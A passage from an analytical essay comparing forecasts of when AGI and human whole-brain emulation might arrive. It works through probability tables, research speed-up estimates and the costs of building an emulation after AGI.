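Top-Expert-Dominating AI would clearly count as AGI. An automated AI researcher might not, because it could excel at machine learning but be bad at other jobs, such as managing a shop. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

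Lifland and colleagues start by estimating how much faster AI makes progress at Anthropic. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, a simple calculation gives

$$1 + 0.8 \times (1.9 - 1) \approx 1.7.$$

This matches their estimate of 1.7. Three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. They then used several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive.

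| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can automate | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing benefit from each extra point on the index of test scores | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model in which better software is enough for runaway progress | Some time in 2027 |
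| Keep only the runs of the group's full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

These results agree well, but nearly all of them depend on Anthropic's data or METR's interpretation of it. If the recent acceleration was partly a lucky year, most of the dates would move later together. Some of the methods could also give dates that are too late, because they ignore the further acceleration that automation would cause. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and acknowledge possible modelling errors, though they think these are very unlikely to change the main conclusion.

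Sentinel, a forecasting group, also moved its estimate for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. That revision is behind Croxton (2026), *‘I was seriously wrong’*. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, but calls this a naive extrapolation. She works at METR but did not work on the report.

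In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the AI commentator Zvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thinks some people are overreacting to a report that mostly confirmed what AI companies had already said.

### Reasons to expect a longer wait

The AI Futures Project has repeatedly moved its forecasts later, which is a reason for caution. FutureSearch, which worked on the original forecast with Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, reports that both moved their dates later during 2025. Kokotajlo's median for AI that codes better than the best human engineers moved to 2029, and Lifland's to about 2032. The project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) then put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had.

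After that, the dates moved earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by November Lifland had moved his date for a Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027. Changing a forecast when new evidence arrives is sensible, but a date that has moved by several years in both directions within 20 months could easily move that much again.

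Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, saw the 2025 delay as vindication. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he argues that AGI probably won't arrive this decade and that the scenario never had a sound analysis behind it. He adds that such predictions help AI companies raise money. That is good reason to distrust the companies' own forecasts, but Todd's comparison shows that most people outside the companies made the opposite mistake. Marcus also wrote before the acceleration that METR found.

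Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts of task length with newer data from OpenAI and Google on how their employees use AI. The tasks that AI completes in real work are much shorter than extrapolations from tests imply. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecast. Naam thinks the tests mislead because a computer has to be able to mark them, which favours tidy problems with clear answers. He had little data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration.

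A company could also automate AI research without getting to AGI soon afterwards. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the question of when AI will take over the research from whether progress will then accelerate. Better AI does more research, which makes AI better still, but each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Progress accelerates only if the first effect is stronger. Davidson thinks the METR report is strong evidence for earlier automation and moderate evidence that progress would then accelerate.

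These objections make 2027 look uncertain but don't support a particular later date. A forecaster who thinks the AI Futures Project's forecast is ten years too early would still expect AGI before 2040. Only the 2023 survey has a median later than 2040, and many of the advances its respondents were asked about have already come sooner than they expected.

### The odds if the two dates are independent

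Estimating which technology will come first requires a range of dates for each. If emulation ever arrives, Sandberg gives it a 2.4% chance of arriving before 2040, 25% by 2053, 50% by 2064 and 75% by 2080. For AGI, we assume an 80% chance by 2040, 90% by 2053, 94% by 2064 and 97% by 2080. These AGI dates are much later than the AI Futures Project expects and much earlier than the survey's, and no forecaster has endorsed these exact numbers.

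If the two dates are independent, the chance that emulation comes first is

$$P(\text{emulation first}) = \sum_k P(\text{emulation arrives in period } k) \times P(\text{no AGI yet}).$$

The chance that AGI hasn't arrived falls during each period, and the dates above don't show when in the period an emulation would appear. The lower figures in the table apply if it appears at the end, and the higher figures apply if it appears at the beginning.

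| Period | Emulation arrives | No AGI yet | Emulation first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2040 | 2.4% | 20–100% | 0.5–2.4% |
| 2040–2053 | 22.6% | 10–20% | 2.3–4.5% |
| 2053–2064 | 25% | 6–10% | 1.5–2.5% |
| 2064–2080 | 25% | 3–6% | 0.8–1.5% |
| After 2080 | 25% | 0–3% | 0–0.8% |
| Total | 100% | | 5–12% |

Using the midpoint of each period after 2040, and a date in the late 2030s for the first row, gives about 8%. Including the 20% of Sandberg's runs that never produced an emulation lowers the range from 5–12% to 4–9%.

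The result depends heavily on the AGI dates, so the next table varies them and keeps Sandberg's emulation dates fixed. The slower distribution has a median close to the survey's 2047 date, and the slowest has a median around the survey's 2116 date for full automation of labour. The other percentages in those rows are illustrative.

| AGI forecast | By 2040 | By 2053 | By 2064 | By 2080 | Emulation first |
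|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster | 95% | 98% | 99% | 99.5% | 1–4% |
| Main example | 80% | 90% | 94% | 97% | 5–12% |
| Slower | 40% | 55% | 65% | 75% | 27–42% |
| Slowest | 10% | 18% | 25% | 33% | 56–79% |

Emulation is more likely to arrive first only if AGI takes about as long as the survey's respondents expected full automation to take. Changing the emulation dates matters less in the main example. If Schons is right and somebody emulates a human brain in 2048, AGI would still have an 80–90% chance of arriving first. If the neuroscientists' median answers are right, with a 10% chance of emulation by 2075 and 50% by 2125, emulation's chance of arriving first falls to roughly 5% at most.

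In October 2024, Metaculus users gave emulation a 3% chance of arriving before AGI, on a question about Hanson's bet with Barnett. This is the closest thing to a market price on the order. It is slightly below the figure in the main example, as the calculation would predict, because Metaculus users expected emulation about nine years later than Sandberg's median and AGI much sooner than 2040. But the question could take decades to settle, so users have little reason to keep their estimates up to date.

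### Why the dates are not independent

In the calculation, an emulation built after 2040 can come first only if AGI is late. The reason for AGI's delay matters a great deal, because some possible reasons would delay emulation too.

| Why AGI is late | Likely effect on emulation | Emulation's chance compared with the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Computing stops getting cheaper | Usually late too | Lower |
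| War or a long depression | Late too | Lower |
| AI developers run out of ideas | Little effect, or more money and staff | Similar or higher |
| Governments ban advanced AI | Little effect, unless the ban covers emulation | Higher |

A hardware stall would delay both technologies, and might delay emulation more, because a detailed brain model probably needs far more computing power than AGI does, and hardware was the most common bottleneck in Sandberg's model. If hardware stalls caused half the cases in which AGI is late, and emulation came even later in all of them, emulation's chance of coming first would roughly halve.

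Better AI would also speed up emulation research, but it would help most in scenarios where AGI arrives early. The calculation treats early emulation as equally likely whether AI advances quickly or slowly, so it overstates emulation's chance of coming first.

A ban on advanced AI works in the opposite direction. Suppose the main example describes what happens without a ban, and there is a 10% chance of a lasting ban that prevents AGI until after 2080 but doesn't slow emulation. Emulation would then come first in at least 75% of the cases with a ban, because that is Sandberg's figure for 2080. Its overall chance would be at least

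$$0.9 \times 5\% + 0.1 \times 75\% = 12\%,$$

and could be as high as about 21%. A one-in-ten chance of a ban would therefore add as much to emulation's chances as a large change in the technical forecasts.

AI development could slow down. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a voluntary global slowdown, which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI support and Nvidia's Huang and President Trump oppose. But a pause of a few years would make little difference to the order, because Sandberg's median date for emulation is almost four decades away.

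A ban that long would be hard to limit to AI. Governments that feared superhuman machines would have reason to restrict emulations too, since a fast enough computer could run thousands of copies of a clever person. To ban only AI, they would also have to allow the software that traces neurons and the large computers needed to run a brain model, while stopping anyone from training AGI on the same computers.

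## How soon emulation would follow AGI

If AGI comes first, it could help build the first emulation. AI that can do nearly all cognitive work can do most of a neuroscientist's job, so the gap between AGI and emulation, which most forecasts put at decades, might shrink to a year or two. Someone who expects AGI in 2030, and thinks people would need until 2064 to emulate a brain without its help, could still expect an emulation in the early 2030s. The length of the gap depends on how much of the remaining work is cognitive and whether anyone still wants an emulation by then.

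### A schedule of seven to twenty months

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the 2026 memo, has the most detailed schedule. It assumes that superintelligent AI will trace neurons and correct the tracings almost for free, design the experiments and write better simulations, leaving only the physical work.

| Stage | Time | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Learn the update rules | 3–12 months | Two to four batches of neurons, which each need one to three months to mature |
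| Test the method on a mouse | 2–4 months | Scanning at least one brain, emulating it and comparing its behaviour |
| Scan a human brain | 2–4 months | Chemical preparation, which takes several weeks, and then imaging |
| Total | 7–20 months | |

The memo puts the total at about six months if everything works the first time, and more plausibly over twelve. The stages add up to slightly more than six months, so some would have to overlap to meet the shorter estimate. The schedule also leaves out testing the finished human emulation. Running it for a simulated year to check that it stays sane and keeps learning would take about two and a half months, even at five times natural speed.

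The memo's twelve months start at superintelligence, which may come well after AGI. Metaculus users expect about 28 months between a weak form of AGI and the first superintelligence, with a range of 8 months to nearly ten years. Adding the twelve months to their 28 would put emulation more than three years after weak AGI.

### Which steps can run side by side

More equipment speeds up scanning a great deal. In the memo's plan, technicians or robots cut the brain into 1.2 million cubes, each a millimetre wide. A cube takes four or five days to process, and adding workers would not shorten this much, because most of that time is spent waiting for gels to set and stains to soak in. Each cube needs only about an hour and a half of hands-on work, so the whole brain needs 1.8 million hours, which 1,000 people could do in a year or 4,000 in three months.

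Finishing the imaging in three months would take about 64,000 fast microscopes of a kind that doesn't exist yet. The world now makes a few hundred comparable instruments a year. Factories could build the microscopes while the neurons were growing, so this needn't add to the schedule. But if the mouse test then showed that the scan had to be finer, tens of thousands of the microscopes might be unsuitable.

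Experiments on neurons can also run in parallel, but only within a batch. A laboratory with enough incubators can grow a million neurons as quickly as a hundred, but it has to wait for the results of one batch before it can use them to design the next. The date of emulation therefore depends more on the number of successive batches than on the total number of experiments, which mostly affects the cost.

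There may be ways to avoid some of the waiting. A LessWrong commenter on *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace* doubts that anyone can be confident such bottlenecks are unavoidable. For instance, a laboratory could start a new batch of neurons every week so that mature ones were always ready. This would help unless the next experiment needed neurons with different genes.

AI could also simulate the chemistry inside neurons instead of growing them. With current algorithms, one simulated measurement would cost $20,000 to $2 million, compared with $30–100 for a real one. Each simulation reveals more than a laboratory measurement because it shows every step of a change, not only the end. Clever AI could make the simulations much cheaper, but somebody would still have to grow at least one batch of real neurons to check the simulations.

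### What a failed test would cost

Suppose learning the rules takes six months, a mouse test three and the human scan three, for a total of a year. If a mouse test fails, the project grows new neurons for two months and tests another mouse for three. If each test has a chance $p$ of succeeding, the average wait in months is

$$12 + 5 \times \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

| Chance that a mouse test succeeds | Average number of failures | Average wait |
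|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 12 months |
| 50% | 1 | 17 months |
| 20% | 4 | 32 months |
| 10% | 9 | 57 months |

These chances are only illustrative, but they show why Schons is sceptical. He expects AI to speed up some parts enormously, but doubts that the gains "will multiply across a pipeline with dozens of sequential dependencies". If there are 30 such steps and each has a 95% chance of working, all 30 work only 21% of the time. AI could improve those odds by working more carefully. At 99% per step, the chance that all 30 work rises to 74%, and the average wait falls from about 31 months to 14.

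Money could also help by paying for parallel tests. If each version of a method had a 10% chance of success, a project that tested ten versions on ten mice at once would have a 65% chance of at least one success. But this assumes that the versions fail for different reasons. If they all left out the same piece of biology, all ten would fail.

Schons worries that an accurate model of a neuron might turn out to need hundreds of molecular labels instead of a few. A microscope that reads five labels per pass would need 20 passes to read 100, so a three-month scan would take five years with the same equipment. If the team discovered this only after scanning a human brain, it would also need another donor. A cautious team might therefore test the method on monkeys first, which would add another stage.

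He also points out that much of the skill involved is tacit, meaning people learn it over years at the bench and rarely write it down. An AI would have to learn it from them or by practising, and practice uses up tissue and time.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The memo quotes Schons's explanation of why recent AI progress hadn't led him to predict earlier dates, and largely agrees with it. The memo reaches a much shorter lag because it assumes superintelligence and somebody willing to spend around $10 billion at once. Its estimate of about a year is reasonable for a project that goes well, but several years seems more likely for a first attempt at something this complicated.

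### How far AI could speed up biology

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei expects powerful AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and neuroscience into 5 to 10 years. His definition of "powerful AI", which he repeats in *The Adolescence of Technology*, includes being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. He thinks that more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, and that these discoveries are often independent, so AI could work on many of them at once. He is very sceptical that AI could achieve a century of progress in a single year, because experiments take time and some have to follow others.

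Amodei makes an exception for uploading. He considers it almost certainly possible in principle, but thinks technological and social obstacles probably put it outside the 5-to-10-year window even with powerful AI. He doesn't explain what the obstacles are.

His general rule would give a more optimistic answer. The table takes three forecasts as dates for emulation without AGI and divides the time remaining until each by ten.

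| Forecast for a human emulation | Years from 2026 | At ten times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Schons, late 2040s | about 22 | 2 years |
| Sandberg, 2064 | 38 | 4 years |
| Surveyed neuroscientists, 2125 | 99 | 10 years |

Amodei must therefore think that uploading is harder than all three forecasts imply, that AI would speed it up less than it would speed up the rest of neuroscience, or that society would hold it back. He and Schons may differ partly because he means copying a particular person, while Schons is forecasting a generic brain. Amodei has worked in neuroscience, and he runs a company that benefits from optimism about AI, so his doubts about uploading deserve some weight.

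A more systematic estimate comes from Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*. They collected 20 reported speed-ups from 16 publications. They concluded that the AI of the time could roughly double the pace of research, and that future AI might do mental work 100 times as fast and laboratory work 25 times as fast. Some of the work depends on living things growing or changing, and AI can't shorten that part:

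$$\text{total time} = \frac{\text{compressible time}}{\text{speed-up}} + \text{fixed time}.$$

Their example is a three-year project with 24 months of mental work, 9 months of laboratory work and 3 months of waiting for biology. With the most advanced AI it takes

$$\frac{24}{100} + \frac{9}{25} + 3 = 3.6\ \text{months}.$$

The emulation project goes ten times as fast as it would without AI, and waiting for biological processes takes up 83% of the shortened schedule. Even infinitely fast AI could only raise the speedup to twelve times.

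The same reasoning applies to emulation. If a twelfth of Schons's 22 years were fixed, AI could cut the wait to just under two years at best. If a quarter were fixed, the minimum would be five and a half years. Nobody has measured the fixed share for emulation, but a one-year lag after AGI would require it to be below 5%. A share that low is conceivable, because only the longest chain of dependent steps counts, but it leaves little room for unexpected delays.

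Hebenstreit and colleagues also questioned eight senior biomedical researchers, seven of whom thought a 25-fold speed-up in running experiments was too high. All eight thought the time scientists take to adopt new tools would limit progress at least moderately. That delay would matter less if AI ran the laboratories. Hebenstreit and colleagues also assume that research methods stay much the same, so their model leaves out the possibility of replacing experiments with simulations.

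Forecasters doubt that uploading will follow AGI quickly. In 2026, 85 Metaculus users together gave a 4.5% chance of a yes on will_aldred's question *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?* (2024), up from 1% in November 2025. On a related question listed on the same page, forecasters gave a 65% chance that radical life extension would be widely available by that point. So they expect AI to transform biology, but apparently think uploading is much harder or that fewer people will work on it.

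The shortest estimate has the least support. Clark (2025), in *Brain uploading by October 2028?*, reports that a forecast co-written by Daniel Kokotajlo predicted that uploading would become an emerging technology in April 2028 and an existing one six months later. Clark gives no reasons for either date beyond the general pace of exponential change.

### Would anyone pay for it?

All these schedules depend on somebody wanting a human emulation enough to build one, and after AGI an employer probably wouldn't. The 20,000 or so AI chips needed to run one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model from early 2026. In the memo's example, an AI model writes a 2,000-word document for a few cents, while an emulation needs several hours at $40,000 an hour. Cheaper chips wouldn't close this gap, because they would make AI cheaper too.

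The remaining customers would want something that AI can't provide. Schons thinks accurate brain models would be valuable scientific tools. Researchers could run some mental-health experiments on them before trying them on a living brain, and could study how brain activity relates to personality and consciousness. These uses don't require an emulation to be cheap or fast. But for many of them, an emulation of a mouse brain or part of a human brain would be enough, so these customers might not pay for the last and most expensive step, emulating a whole human brain.

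People who want to outlive their bodies have a stronger reason to want a whole-brain emulation. But if the forecasters are right about life extension, healthy people would have little reason to choose a scan that destroys the brain. The most committed customers might be people who are already preserved, or those acting for them, since ordinary medicine could not help the preserved.

The price may matter less after AGI. Five technology companies already spend about $10 billion on capital investments every four days, and an economy full of AI workers could be much richer. A few wealthy enthusiasts or one interested government could pay for a first emulation. Running large numbers of them would be harder. Metaculus users estimate that if digital people exist five years after AGI, there will be about 375,000 of them, with a range from 659 to 377 million. At 20,000 chips each, 375,000 emulations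 would need 7.5 billion chips, or 75 times the world's projected stock at the end of 2027.

Weak demand could delay emulation after AGI more than the difficulty of the biology does. AI might be able to produce an emulation within two years but not do so for twenty, because the AI's owners have more profitable uses for it.

### How a pause in AI would change the lag

A pause before AGI would delay both technologies. Suppose AGI would otherwise arrive in 2030 and an emulation in 2033, and a pause holds AGI back until 2045. Without AGI's help, emulation would probably slip into the 2040s. It might still follow AGI by about three years, or less if researchers had made good progress during the pause. Emulation would come first only if the pause lasted longer than people needed to develop it with the AI they already had.

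The memo estimates that if AGI is 20 years away, everything emulation researchers do before then will shorten the wait between AGI and whole-brain emulation by only three months, because AI would redo most of it. This is hard to reconcile with Schons's forecast of a working mouse emulation in the 2030s. Researchers who started with one could skip much of the testing and would already know many of the update rules.

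A pause that began after AGI but before superintelligence would help emulation more, because AGI could work on emulation while its own development was paused. However, *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that solving anywhere from 5% to 95% of the problems of emulation would be dangerous because it would advance AI. Governments that accepted this argument might not allow AGI to work on emulation.

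The pause would also have to last the $T$ months needed to build an emulation. If it has the same chance $h$ of collapsing each month, the chance that it lasts that long is $e^{-hT}$. The table uses the shortest and longest waits from the mouse-test calculation.

| Average length of the pause | Emulation takes 12 months | Emulation takes 57 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 37% | 1% |
| 3 years | 72% | 21% |
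| 10 years | 90% | 62% |

A short pause would thus be enough only if nearly everything worked the first time. Spending on emulation before AGI would barely change this. The memo estimates that $100 million would bring an emulation forward by about nine days, raising its chance of arriving before the pause collapsed by less than one percentage point.
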